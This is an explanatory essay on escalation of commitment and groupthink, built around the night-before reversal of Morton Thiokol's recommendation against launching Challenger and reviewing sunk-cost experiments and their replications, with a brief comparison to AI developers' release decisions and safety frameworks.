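# Escalation of commitment and groupthink in high-stakes decisions under deadline pressure

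## A launch refused and approved in one night: the Challenger decision and the terms needed

Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after evidence that it is going badly. In groupthink, a term from the psychologist Irving Janis, a cohesive group's desire for agreement overrides its appraisal of the alternatives. Researchers have used both ideas, along with work on judgement under time pressure, to explain why organisations facing a deadline sometimes refuse a dangerous plan and then approve it within hours or days, with little new evidence. The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 is a standard example. Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster motors, advised against the launch the evening before and withdrew the advice before midnight. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people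 aboard died.

A presidential commission under William Rogers, a former US secretary of state, questioned most of the people involved within weeks. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* is the main source for what follows. As far as the witnesses knew, nobody had recorded the crucial telephone conference, so the account relies on notes, charts and the memories of people who had much at stake. The witnesses agree on the sequence of events but disagree on some of the exact words used.

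### The seal that worried the engineers

Workers at the launch site built each of the shuttle's two booster motors by stacking four steel segments already packed with propellant. Where two segments met, a tongue on the upper one fitted into a slot on the lower, and two rubber O-rings ran round the joint to hold in the hot gas. Engineers called the ring nearer the gas the primary seal and the one behind it the secondary.

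The rings were squeezed into place, but they also needed gas pressure to seal the joint. At ignition the gas pushed on a layer of putty, the putty compressed the air in front of it, and the air forced the primary ring into the gap. This had to happen in a fraction of a second, because the same pressure bent the joint and widened the gap. Roger Boisjoly's *Ethical Decisions* puts the widening at 0.042 inches, about a millimetre. Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had worked on the joints since 1981, was to argue hardest against the launch.

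Cold slows the ring's response because the rubber hardens and springs back less readily, and the grease around it thickens. Boisjoly compared the difference to that between pushing a sponge into a crack and pushing a brick into it. He estimated that the secondary ring would very probably seal if the primary failed in the first 170 milliseconds. Between 170 and 330 milliseconds it was less likely to seal, and after that there was very probably no working backup. He feared that a cold ring would move too late and use up the period when the backup was most reliable.

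NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, had accepted in December 1982 that the secondary ring was not a dependable backup. According to the Rogers Commission, Marshall then reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, the class for parts whose failure alone could destroy the vehicle. Flights continued under a series of waivers, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan later used as a leading example of what she called the normalisation of deviance.

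Tests after the accident supported the worry, at least for a tightly fitting joint. Challenger's suspect joint had an average starting gap of about 0.004 inches. The Rogers Commission found that in small-scale tests with that gap, the ring failed to seal at 25 °F (−4 °C) and did not seal consistently without leaking until 55 °F (13 °C). With a gap five times as wide, it mostly sealed even at 25 °F.

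### The afternoon of 27 January

NASA divided responsibility for a launch into four levels. Contractors such as Thiokol were Level IV. Project managers at the NASA centres were Level III, which for the boosters meant Lawrence Mulloy and his superior Stanley Reinartz, both of Marshall. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme from Johnson Space Center, was Level II. Jesse Moore, NASA's associate administrator for space flight, was Level I. Each level certified to the next that its part was ready to fly. They had completed this for Challenger by 15 January, and no certificate mentioned a problem with the O-rings.

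At 12:36 p.m. on Monday 27 January (all times are Eastern), mission managers called off that day's launch because of crosswinds. They asked everyone concerned whether anything stood in the way of a second attempt at 9:38 the next morning, and nobody raised the booster seals. When the managers met again at 2 p.m., the forecast was for about eleven hours in the low twenties Fahrenheit. They discussed drains, shower water and the fire suppression system, decided to continue the countdown and fuelling, and asked all team members to call if a problem came up.

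Concern about the cold was already coming up in Utah, where Thiokol had its plant. At about one o'clock, a Marshall manager had asked a Thiokol colleague whether the cold worried the company, and the colleague passed the question on. Robert Ebeling, a manager at the plant, got the engineers together at 2:30. He remembered them as adamant, because the forecast was far below any temperature they had data for. At about four he telephoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy Space Center in Florida, who obtained the launch pad forecast, which gave a low of 22 °F and about 26 °F (−3 °C) at launch time. McDonald testified, in the Rogers Commission's *Hearings of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), that he asked the plant to have engineering make the decision, without programme management, and to have the engineers name a temperature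 at which they would launch.

The first conference call began at 5:45 p.m., before anyone had charts. Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, thought Thiokol was asking for a delay, while Reinartz thought it was raising questions that needed looking into but not making a recommendation. Lovingood called him at about 6:30 to say that they should not launch if Thiokol persisted, and suggested warning Aldrich. Reinartz did not warn Aldrich, and he confirmed to the Rogers Commission that he had chosen to keep the matter from Level II. At about 7:00 he and Mulloy told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, in Lucas's motel room that Thiokol was concerned about the cold. Lucas asked them to keep him informed.

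### The teleconference

In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly says Thiokol's engineers had less than an hour to prepare their fourteen charts. He first presented this account in a talk at MIT in January 1987, a year after the accident, and was openly angry at the managers he describes. His account matches the sworn testimony on the main events, but it adds scolding looks and lowered voices, which call for some caution.

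The faxes arrived late, with some charts handwritten, and the second call began at 8:45 instead of 8:15. Thirty-four people in Utah, Alabama and Florida took part. The engineers argued mainly from one flight. In January 1985 a shuttle had flown with its O-rings at 53 °F (12 °C), the coldest until then. Inspectors later found jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had blown past the primary seal. The blackened grease covered an arc of 80 degrees in one booster and 110 degrees in the other. Thiokol predicted that Challenger's rings would be at about 29 °F.

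This evidence was open to dispute. Gas had also got past the primary ring on a flight in October 1985, with the rings at 75 °F. Four test motors with rings at 47 to 52 °F had shown no leak, and neither had some small-scale tests with cold gas at 30 °F. Boisjoly replied that the soot from the warm flight was lighter and covered less of the joint. McDonald pointed out that technicians had repaired the putty in the test motors before firing them. The small-scale rig, Boisjoly wrote later, was a solid block of metal whose gap never opened as a real joint's would. But when NASA staff asked him that night to put numbers on his concern, he had to say he could not, although he had been trying to get better data since October.

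Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, presented the conclusion that NASA should not launch until the O-rings were at 53 °F or above, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. Mulloy then asked Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice-president who signed the company's flight approvals, for his recommendation. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice.

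George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said that he was "appalled". He later testified that he had said "somewhat appalled" and was referring to Thiokol's reading of some of the data. He also said on the call that he would not launch over the contractor's objection, which Mulloy, McDonald and Boisjoly remember too. Reinartz remarked that he had thought the motor was qualified to fly between 40 and 90 °F. Mulloy argued that nothing in the charts changed the reasoning behind earlier shuttle flights, and he objected to Thiokol proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch.

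Mulloy is also supposed to have made the most quoted remark of the night, asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He told the Rogers Commission that he might have used some of those words, but believed that only people in the room at Kennedy had heard them. He said his point was what a standing 53-degree rule would do to the launch schedule. Cecil Houston, who ran Marshall's office at Kennedy, seemed less alarmed. McDonald recalled him saying that morning temperatures would probably be back in the fifties by about Thursday, two days after the planned launch.

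### Five minutes that lasted thirty

At about 10:30 p.m. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line. Most witnesses thought the request came from Kilminster. McDonald told the Rogers Commission in a closed session on 10 February that NASA had found the recommendation unacceptable and asked for a reassessment. Mulloy denied that NASA had directed Thiokol to do anything.

The caucus took about half an hour. About ten engineers sat in the room in Utah with four senior managers: Lund, Kilminster, Calvin Wiggins (head of the space division) and Jerald Mason (the senior vice-president in charge of the site). Mason began by saying that they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, who supervised the work on the motor cases, went up to the managers, put a pad of paper in front of them and sketched the joint again. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot from the two flights. Each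 gave up when he saw he was not getting through. Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favour of launching that night, although only he and Thompson continued to oppose it vigorously.

Mason remembered the half hour as a technical discussion. Somebody brought up tests in which Thiokol had cut pieces out of O-rings to find out when they would stop sealing. The rings still sealed with cuts of 0.125 inches, about three times the erosion on the January 1985 flight. The tests were not new, but Mason said they had not come across clearly earlier in the evening. They measured how much damage a ring could take, whereas the engineers mainly feared that a cold ring would not seat in time.

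The four managers then held a final review among themselves. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, who had read out the recommendation against launching earlier that evening, went along with withdrawing it. He and Mason recalled a calm, rational discussion in which people interpreted the facts differently, leaving management to make a judgement call. Boisjoly wrote that Mason had asked in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly, and that no one answered.

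Meanwhile McDonald was still arguing for delay in the conference room at Kennedy. He proposed launching in the late afternoon, when he expected temperatures of 48 to 50 °F. He was told that NASA had considered that and dropped it because of visibility or weather at one of the emergency landing sites across the Atlantic.

At about eleven Kilminster came back on the line and read out Thiokol's new position from a notepad. He conceded that the O-rings would be 20 °F colder than on the January 1985 flight, that colder rings would be harder and slower to seat, and that more gas might get past the primary ring. But he said that the temperature data were not conclusive, that the rings could withstand three times the erosion seen on the earlier flight, and that the secondary ring would seat if the primary did not. Thiokol therefore recommended launching on 28 January.

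Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed. Hardy and Mulloy testified that nobody did. The Online Ethics Center's *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch* gives a version of Boisjoly's story in which he was so upset that he could not remember the question. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, the call ended at about 11:15, and Kilminster sent a signed fax half an hour later. McDonald, still objecting, said he would not want to be the one to explain the launch to a board of inquiry.

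The Rogers Commission found that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Mason had told the commission's investigators that Marshall's remarks made little difference to his thinking.

### Who knew what

The officials who made the final decision did not hear about the refusal. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about rough seas, which were keeping the recovery ships away from where the boosters would come down, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy said this was because Thiokol's concern did not involve breaking a launch rule and was a Level III matter that had been settled at that level. At five the next morning he told Lucas that the concern was resolved.

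| Official | Knowledge before the launch |
|---|---|
| Jesse Moore, Level I | Did not know of Thiokol's objection, or of the six consecutive waivers of a launch constraint on the booster |
| Arnold Aldrich, Level II | Did not know of the objection or the waivers; knew about ice on the pad and the recovery ships |
| Gene Thomas, launch director | Did not know of the objection or the waivers; testified that with the 53 °F advice he would not have launched below that temperature |
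| William Lucas, director of Marshall, outside the launch chain | Knew that some at Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53 °F; saw the fax and took the matter as closed |
| Stanley Reinartz and Lawrence Mulloy, Level III | Heard the refusal and the approval, but not the discussion during the caucus |
| Thiokol's four managers, Level IV | Heard everything, including the engineers' continued objections |

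Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m.

### The terms

A go/no-go decision is a yes-or-no decision about whether to proceed with a prepared action at a set time. Major General Donald Kutyna, a member of the Rogers Commission, told one witness that "maybe" was not an answer at a launch conference. Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, had given an unclear answer at nine on the morning of the launch, when managers asked about the thick ice on the launch tower. Rockwell's division president in California had concluded that a launch was unsafe, but his representative at Kennedy told the meeting that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. Aldrich took this as a reservation. The Commission also found it hard to call the statement a recommendation against launching, though it thought the decision to go ahead was questionable.

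The burden of proof is the rule, stated or tacit, that determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Nobody on the teleconference could prove that the seals would fail or that they would hold. Early in the evening, Thiokol treated this uncertainty as a reason to stay within past experience. At eleven, Kilminster cited the inconclusiveness of the data as part of the case for launching. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, and that on this night the roles were reversed: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He noticed the change only days later. The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, pointed out that such proof was impossible, since five of Challenger's six joints of this kind did not fail. Hardy did not think the evening unusual. He said that he had heard similar questioning at many earlier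 reviews, and that nobody had kept anyone from speaking.

Time pressure is the perceived shortage of time to decide, whether or not the deadline is fixed. On 27 January, people had an hour to make charts and asked for five minutes to reconsider them, so they were short of time, but the deadline was less firm. NASA had chosen the 9:38 launch time only that afternoon, after the crosswinds, and Challenger launched two hours later than planned. Houston estimated that the weather the engineers wanted was about two days away.

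A reversal is a change from refusal to approval, or from approval to refusal, on substantially the same plan. It comes in three kinds.

- **A refusal withdrawn.** The decision-makers first say no and then say yes to the same thing. Thiokol's change of position is one: the hardware, the launch time and the forecast were the same at eleven as they had been at nine.
- **A rejected plan redrawn and approved.** Somebody changes the plan after the refusal, and the new version passes. Had NASA taken up McDonald's late-afternoon launch, with the air more than 20 °F warmer, Challenger would have been a case of this. Everything then depends on whether the change removes the danger behind the refusal. If it does, the plan is no longer substantially the same, and the word "reversal" fits only loosely.
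- **An approval withdrawn.** The decision-makers have said yes and take it back, as NASA did at 12:36 p.m. on the 27th when it called off a launch that every level had certified.

None of the three is by definition a mistake. People may change their minds because they have learned something or because somebody has pressured them, and the label applies in both cases.

Companies that develop artificial intelligence face the same kind of decision. A release decision is a developer's decision to make a model available to users outside the company. Many developers have published a safety framework, a set of rules that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. A capability threshold is a level at which the framework requires more safeguards. For example, a framework might set a threshold at the point where a model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and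 require stronger protection against theft and misuse from there on. NASA's nearest equivalent was its launch commit criteria, the conditions it had set in advance for allowing a launch. They contained no temperature limit for the booster joints, and Mulloy objected to Thiokol's attempt to add one the night before the launch.

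## Escalation of commitment

Feldman and Wong name three conditions for escalation of commitment: sunk costs, negative feedback showing that things have departed from expectations, and a decision between escalating and de-escalating. Sunk costs are money, time or effort already spent that cannot be recovered. De-escalation means reducing or ending commitment to a course of action that is going badly. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, describe the first condition more narrowly, as investment that follows from an initial choice made to reach a goal. Thiokol faced much the same conditions in January 1986. It had been building shuttle boosters for years, had seen soot behind the seals, and had to decide whether the next flight should go ahead.

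The sunk cost effect, the tendency to let past spending influence a present choice, is one of several possible causes of escalation. It can also occur without bad news, as when somebody goes to a play mainly because the ticket was expensive.

Persistence is often sensible. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, discuss a person who has waited a long time for a bus and wonders whether to take a taxi. Gregory Northcraft and Gerrit Wolf had pointed out that waiting longer makes the wait more likely to pay off, so patience need not be an error. Calling a decision escalation in the critical sense requires showing that stopping had better prospects at the time. Kelly and Milkman, in *Escalation of Commitment*, therefore describe the choice as a dilemma between moving what is left to something more promising and holding on in case persistence eventually works.

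Escalation also differs from risk-taking. Someone who would accept the same gamble with nothing already invested is taking it because they like the odds, rightly or wrongly. A useful check is to ask whether the decision-maker would start the project today, knowing what they know now, if somebody else had paid for everything so far.

### Self-justification

The best-known experiment is by Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. He had 240 business students play a financial decision-maker at a company. Some students chose which of two divisions, consumer or industrial, would receive $10 million, while others read that another financial officer had made the choice. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which either the chosen division had recovered and the other had declined, or the reverse. The students then divided another $20 million between the two divisions, and Staw measured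 commitment by how much they gave to the division that had received the first payment.

Students gave that division more if they had chosen it themselves or if its results were bad, and they gave it most when both were true. Staw attributed this to self-justification, in which the person responsible invests more, hoping to prove the first decision right, because stopping would mean admitting a mistake. A later review, *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (Staw, 1981), describes how this can become a cycle, because people who have suffered a setback can often recover their losses by committing even more.

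The finding has not replicated well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the experiment with 365 participants and found no escalation. People simply put more money into the projects that looked more promising. Dhanda and colleagues had already run a closer copy in 2018, though they published it only in 2025. They registered their plan in advance and used Staw's own materials with 400 American adults recruited online. The participants gave the previously chosen division these average amounts, in millions of dollars out of 20:

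| Who made the first choice | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 8.41 | 11.49 |
| Another financial officer | 6.99 | 9.02 |

Responsibility affected funding about as much as in Staw's 1976 study. But bad results made people give less, the opposite of what Staw found, and there was no reliable evidence that the effect of responsibility depended on whether results were bad. Even participants who had picked the failing division themselves gave it less than half the money.

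Dhanda and colleagues count the responsibility effect as support for self-justification, but the support is fairly weak. Having made the initial choice themselves added $1.42 million after bad results and $2.47 million after good ones, whereas the effect should be larger after bad results if people were defending a mistake. A simpler reading is that people who picked a division had reasons for liking it and still had them five years later in the scenario, while those who inherited a colleague's choice had no such attachment. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* lists preference for the initial decision as a cause of escalation separate from responsibility. It also notes that almost no experiments on responsibility have used decisions with real consequences.

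Dhanda and colleagues suggest that translating the materials into Polish may have caused the 2021 failure. That explanation seems unnecessary, since their own English-speaking participants also moved money towards the better division. The open-science organisation FORRT's register of replications lists two attempts for Staw's paper, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, the failed Polish one and one with mixed results. The earlier dates from 2021, so researchers relied on the finding for 45 years before anyone published a replication that the register could include.

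Dhanda and colleagues also found no support for a related idea, that people persist because they expect to regret quitting. In another of their experiments, 568 people imagined a $10 bet that a bus would arrive soon and said how willing they were to continue it. It made no difference whether they had started the bet themselves, or whether they would learn the outcome if they dropped it. The 2007 experiments that this one replicated had reported sizeable effects of both.

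### Sunk costs and the framing of losses

The evidence that past spending influences choices is stronger, and much of it comes from Arkes and Blumer. In their most quoted experiment, students imagined running an airline company that had spent most of a $10 million research budget on a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, a competitor started selling a faster and cheaper plane of the same kind. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the last 10% of the budget. In another group, who were asked about spending $1 million on the same unpromising idea with nothing invested yet, only 10 of 60 agreed.

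Arkes and Blumer also described the airline in the third person, so students no longer imagined themselves as its president. Of 58 students, 37 still wanted to finish the plane, compared with 2 of 37 who would have started it. Being in charge made people somewhat more willing to continue, but most of the effect remained without it. Self-justification does not easily explain this, because these students had no earlier decision of their own to defend.

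Arkes and Blumer explained the pattern with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from some reference point, and each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Someone who has lost a lot therefore feels further losses only faintly but finds a chance to break even very attractive.

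Suppose, for example, that a company has spent $9 million, and that spending another $1 million gives it a probability *p* of earning back $10 million; otherwise it earns nothing. On average, the last million pays for itself only if *p* is above 10%. Now suppose the pleasure of gaining *x* million is √*x*, and the pain of losing *x* million is 2√*x*.

A manager who counts from the start of the project sees stopping as a sure loss of $9 million, which feels like −2√9 = −6. Continuing leads either to breaking even or to a loss of $10 million, which feels like −2√10 ≈ −6.32. If *p*, the chance of breaking even, is 8%, continuing has a value of 0.92 × −6.32 ≈ −5.82. That is slightly better than −6, so the manager continues, even though spending the last million loses $200,000 on average. The manager would continue at any *p* above about 5%.

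A manager who has written off the nine million sees stopping as zero. Continuing then means an 8% chance of gaining nine million and a 92% chance of losing one million, with a value of 0.08 × 3 − 0.92 × 2 = −1.60. This manager stops, and would want at least a 40% chance of success before continuing. A manager who has not written off the money has the same information and the same attitude to gains and losses, but measures them from a different starting point. Kahneman and Tversky also found that people give extra weight to outcomes that are certain, which makes the sure loss from stopping look even worse to the second manager.

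Arkes and Blumer thought that prospect theory described the behaviour without explaining it, and proposed that it comes from people not wanting to appear wasteful. In one of their questions, a student had bought a TV dinner for $3 and an identical one for $5, and could eat only one. Most had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and only 2 the $3 dinner. The same motive can stop people from spending. In another question, a printing company could buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent press for $10,000. 77% of students wanted the press when told that the company had just bought new trucks, but only 53% did when told that it had just paid $200,000 for a press of its own, because the bargain would make that purchase look foolish.

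Some of these demonstrations are weaker than their fame suggests. In one, Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that they had paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more, then found that both were on the same weekend. Slightly more than half chose Michigan. But when the story was changed so that the student had won a free trip to either place, about half still chose the $100 trip. Nobody in that version had paid anything, so the students may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better holiday.

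In their field experiment, they randomly gave some buyers of $15 season tickets at a university theatre a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The groups did not differ reliably over the last five plays. Each group had only 17 to 19 people, and the difference over the first five plays was barely significant in a one-sided test.

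Across 98 effect sizes pooled from research between 1976 and 2013, larger sunk costs moved decisions in the expected direction by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. Familiarity with economics did not reliably reduce it. When people had only to use something they had paid for, the effect faded over time, as it did at the theatre. When a project needed more money to continue, the effect was larger after a long delay between investments. Most of these experiments used imaginary scenarios, though. In a computer game run by Friedman and colleagues (2007), players paid to sail to islands and then paid to dig for treasure, and most of them ignored the cost of the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging.

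### The wish to finish

In the airline story, the company that had spent 90% of the money had also finished 90% of the work. Students who voted to continue might have been unwilling to waste nine million dollars, or they might have wanted to finish a nearly complete project. In a 1990 experiment, Howard Garland found that people became steadily more willing to fund a project as the share of its budget already spent increased. Either sunk costs or a wish to finish could explain this result.

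Garland himself argued in the 1990s, with Donald Conlon and others, that experimenters had often mistaken the effect of being close to completion for an effect of sunk costs. To separate the two effects, researchers have to vary the money spent while holding progress constant, and vice versa. This is possible because a project can be almost finished after little spending or barely begun after a lot.

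The theatre experiment suggests that a wish to finish is not the whole explanation, because a subscriber who skips a play leaves no project incomplete. Across the pooled studies, the effect was slightly larger for using things already paid for than for continuing projects (0.58 against 0.44 standard deviations), although the difference could easily be chance. For projects, the wish to finish is hard to separate from the effect of what has already been spent. Liang connects escalation in product development with the goal gradient, the tendency to try harder as a goal gets closer. Splitting a project into sub-goals may therefore bring people close to a goal repeatedly.

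Wanting to finish can also be reasonable. If a company has spent nine million on a project and spending one million more will bring in three, it loses seven million by finishing and nine million by stopping. Finishing is then the better choice, even though starting the project was a mistake. Go/no-go decisions usually come at this late stage, when both the psychological pull and the financial case for going ahead are strongest. It is therefore hard to tell from the decision alone which of them led an organisation to go ahead.

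### Reputation and inertia

People who persist may also be protecting their standing with others. In *Staying the course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) ran three preregistered experiments with 3,888 people in all to test whether sticking with a failing course makes someone look trustworthy. It does, and in two experiments reported by Umphres (2020), observers trusted people who persisted 29% more than people who had pulled back. Umphres also found that observers rated those who persisted as more competent, warm and confident if they had already invested something. When there was no earlier investment, observers preferred people who declined to invest.

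The observers' view had some support, as Dorison and colleagues report that people who had escalated later returned 15% more money when somebody had to trust them. These people were just as likely to escalate in private as in public, so they were probably not performing for an audience. Dorison and colleagues suggest that they had internalised how others would judge them. Another possible explanation is that people who keep promises are also slow to abandon projects, whether or not anyone is watching. Georgetown University describes discussions in which executives repeatedly said that abandoning commitments was politically damaging.

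Organisations also have reasons to continue that do not depend on how anyone feels about a past decision. Staff, contracts and budgets are already in place, and people outside the organisation come to rely on the project. Arkes and Blumer quote two US senators who defended the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway in 1981, when Congress was reviewing its funding. One said that ending a project after investing $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer acknowledge that the senators may have had other motives, but they evidently expected the argument to persuade people. A nuclear industry executive said more frankly that the trick was to start building plants before opponents could challenge them, because nobody would stop once the steel and concrete were in the ground.

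Barry Staw and Jerry Ross argued in 1989 that escalation usually comes from many small influences, none strong enough alone to keep people in a losing situation. Routine can be one such influence. Once managers had decided to continue Challenger's countdown, the launch would happen unless somebody intervened.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) used meta-analysis to compare the many proposed causes of escalation after more than 35 years of research. Sunk costs are only one of those causes, so doubts about Staw's experiment leave much of the research unaffected, though they do weaken the popular picture of a person who keeps investing to avoid admitting a mistake.

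### Groups

Most of this research studies individuals, but groups make most high-stakes decisions. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* reports that researchers have observed escalation in groups too. In a simulation by Huang and colleagues (2019), 66 teams made decisions over 569 rounds, and shared hope increased their escalation more than shared fear reduced it. Kier and colleagues (2022) found that a recommendation from the team made entrepreneurs more likely to stay with a losing project. Neither study establishes whether groups escalate more than individuals would in the same position. A group offers more chances for someone to object, but its members can also encourage one another, and several of them may have voted for the project before it began to fail.

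### How an earlier mistake affects the next decision

The classic experiments don't account for a decision-maker's experience with earlier projects. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) examines how that experience affects managers' later decisions. A manager can make the mistake of continuing a project that fails or dropping one that would have succeeded. Nickel and colleagues expected managers to avoid repeating whichever mistake they had just made.

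In the first experiment, 126 European innovation managers imagined working for a maker of car sensors. Half read that in their last recommendation they had supported a brake sensor, which then failed. The other half read that they had advised caution about the sensor and a competitor had then succeeded with a similar product. All of them then assessed an airbag sensor on which the company had already spent €15.68 million. Launching it would cost another €3 million, and its forecasts missed all of the company's targets, including an annual profit of €500,000, when only €250,000 was forecast.

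Nearly half the managers recommended continuing. On an 11-point scale, those who had missed an opportunity were 1.18 points more willing to continue than those who had backed a flop, a small to moderate effect. Because the study had no group without an earlier mistake, it cannot show whether missing an opportunity made managers bolder, backing a flop made them more cautious, or both.

In the second experiment, 176 American managers made the earlier mistake themselves. They had to decide whether to launch a self-repairing concrete worth an estimated $1.16 million or sell the technology for $1.10 million. Whatever they chose, they were told it had been the wrong choice. They then returned to an adhesive they had approved earlier. It was now worth an estimated $1.17 million, and another company was offering $1.8 million for it. On those figures they should have sold, but 64% recommended continuing.

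The managers who had missed out on the concrete were again more willing to continue with the adhesive, by 0.70 points. The managers had sorted themselves into the two groups, but this should have worked against the result, because those who launched the concrete were presumably more persistent to begin with. A more serious concern is that the raw correlation between the type of mistake and willingness to continue was only 0.06. The effect became statistically reliable only after Nickel and colleagues adjusted for the managers' appetite for risk and knowledge of the industry.

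They had also expected regret to explain the effect, because managers who had backed a flop would fear regretting another launch and those who had missed an opportunity would fear regretting another cancellation. As expected, managers who feared regretting a launch were less willing to continue, and those who feared regretting a cancellation were more willing. But across the whole sample, the type of earlier mistake did not reliably change either fear. Only managers with certain motivations showed a link. Those least concerned with duties and avoiding losses anticipated more regret about continuing after a flop, and those most concerned with achievement anticipated more regret about cancelling after a missed opportunity. These subgroup results need repeating, because the sample was small and one result only just reached significance.

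If the main finding applied to safety decisions, an organisation would be more willing to proceed after a recent needless delay and more willing to refuse after a recent accident. Nickel and colleagues did not test this. The managers in their study were choosing whether to fund a weak product, and no lives were at stake.

### How a theory of persistence can explain a reversal

Escalation research is about people who stick to a course of action, so it seems poorly suited to explaining why people would reject a plan and approve it the same night. The need to justify their earlier decision might even have kept them from reversing it. Robert Lund had told people in three states that Thiokol recommended against launching, and defending his earlier decisions could have meant standing by that recommendation.

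Whether the launch approval counts as escalation depends on what Thiokol and NASA were committed to. If they were committed to the shuttle programme and its launch date, the refusal was a brief interruption. The approval looks like a change of mind within that one evening, but it returned them to a course they had followed for several years.

On this view, each mechanism makes a refusal more likely to be reversed than an approval. Someone who stands by a refusal may have to admit that earlier approvals were mistaken, while withdrawing it means disowning only a few hours' work. Thiokol's earlier approvals included every flight since Marshall had stopped relying on the secondary ring. A refusal also leaves a nearly completed task unfinished, and someone has to keep defending the refusal while preparations continue.

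Loss framing adds to this, because a delay is a certain loss while an accident is only a possible one. Suppose a delay means losing 4 units for sure, and going ahead carries some chance of losing 100. Leaving lives aside, going ahead loses less on average only if the chance of an accident is below 4%. If the pain of a loss is again 2√*x*, the delay feels like −4 and the accident like −20, so going ahead seems better at any risk below 20%. But according to prospect theory, people also give small probabilities too much weight, which is one reason they buy insurance, and this makes going ahead seem worse. Which effect is stronger depends on how vividly they imagine the accident.

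The theory therefore predicts that organisations already committed to going ahead will reverse refusals more readily than approvals. The prediction does not apply when engineers have fixed the fault behind the refusal or important new evidence has arrived.

A fair test of escalation of commitment would compare how often people reverse approvals and refusals each time they reconsider them. A simple count of reversals would favour the theory even if nobody were biased, because refusals get more opportunities to be overturned. A refused plan usually stays available and can come back for approval the next week, whereas an approved plan is soon carried out, and approval for a shuttle launch cannot be withdrawn after liftoff.

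Researchers would also have to establish the commitment before they know the outcome, from announced dates, money spent or signed certificates. Otherwise they can always find some commitment that the final decision served. For example, NASA called off Challenger's 27 January launch because of crosswinds, without requiring proof that the shuttle would crash. A defender of the theory can say that a one-day delay left the programme's schedule intact, while Thiokol's 53-degree limit also threatened future launches. That may be true, and Lawrence Mulloy did object to the limit on those grounds. But because the theory can explain both the postponement and the next day's launch after the fact, neither gives it much support.

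Several findings would count against it:

- In matched cases, with equal opportunities to reconsider and no important new evidence, organisations withdraw approvals as often as refusals.
- Refusals are just as fragile in new projects, with little money spent and no announced date, as in old and expensive ones.
- People who had no part in the earlier decisions, and nothing to gain from the project, overturn refusals as readily as those who did.
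- Where an organisation has committed itself to stopping something, its decisions to stop are still the easier ones to reverse.

The last of these would be especially informative. Suppose a company has publicly promised to withdraw a product, has paid for the withdrawal, and then hesitates. The company is committed to stopping, so the theory predicts that a decision to keep selling will be less stable than a decision to withdraw. If companies in that position still tend to return to selling, the cause is more likely to be a general preference for going ahead than escalation of commitment.

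Feldman and Wong propose a different cause, that negative feedback makes people want to act, whatever the action is. On that view, whether people continue or stop depends on which option feels more like action. Launching may feel more like action than waiting does, but ordering a redesign feels like action too. An experiment could keep the investment and the odds the same, describe either continuing or stopping as the active choice, and test whether people's decisions follow the description or their earlier commitment.

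## Groupthink

Thiokol's managers agreed on the new recommendation within half an hour, in a room where no engineer had spoken in favour of launching. Escalation of commitment may explain why each manager wanted to go ahead, but it does less to explain how they came to agree. Irving Janis of Yale University developed the theory of groupthink to explain this kind of agreement.

Janis started from the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, after which President John F. Kennedy asked how he and his advisers could have been so stupid. In *Groupthink*, an early draft of his work on the subject, Janis wrote that stupidity was certainly not the cause, because few American governments had ever assembled so much intellectual talent. He looked instead at how the advisers worked as a group.

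### The causal chain

Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, a long critique, set out Janis's theory as a causal chain.

Groupthink starts with the conditions in which a group works. Janis thought that the group had to be at least moderately cohesive, meaning that members valued belonging to it, but that cohesion alone would not produce groupthink. The surrounding organisation may also have structural faults. It may isolate the group from outsiders, let the leader push a favourite solution, lack rules that require methodical work, or recruit people of similar background and ideology. Finally, the situation may be provocative. The group may face a serious threat and see little hope of a better solution than the leader's, or its members may have lost confidence after a recent failure, during a very hard task, or because every option seems morally wrong.

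Under these conditions, members begin to seek agreement for its own sake. Janis listed eight symptoms:

- an illusion of invulnerability
- shared rationalisations that discount warnings
- a belief that the group is inherently moral
- stereotyped views of outsiders
- pressure on members who disagree
- self-censorship
- an illusion that everyone agrees
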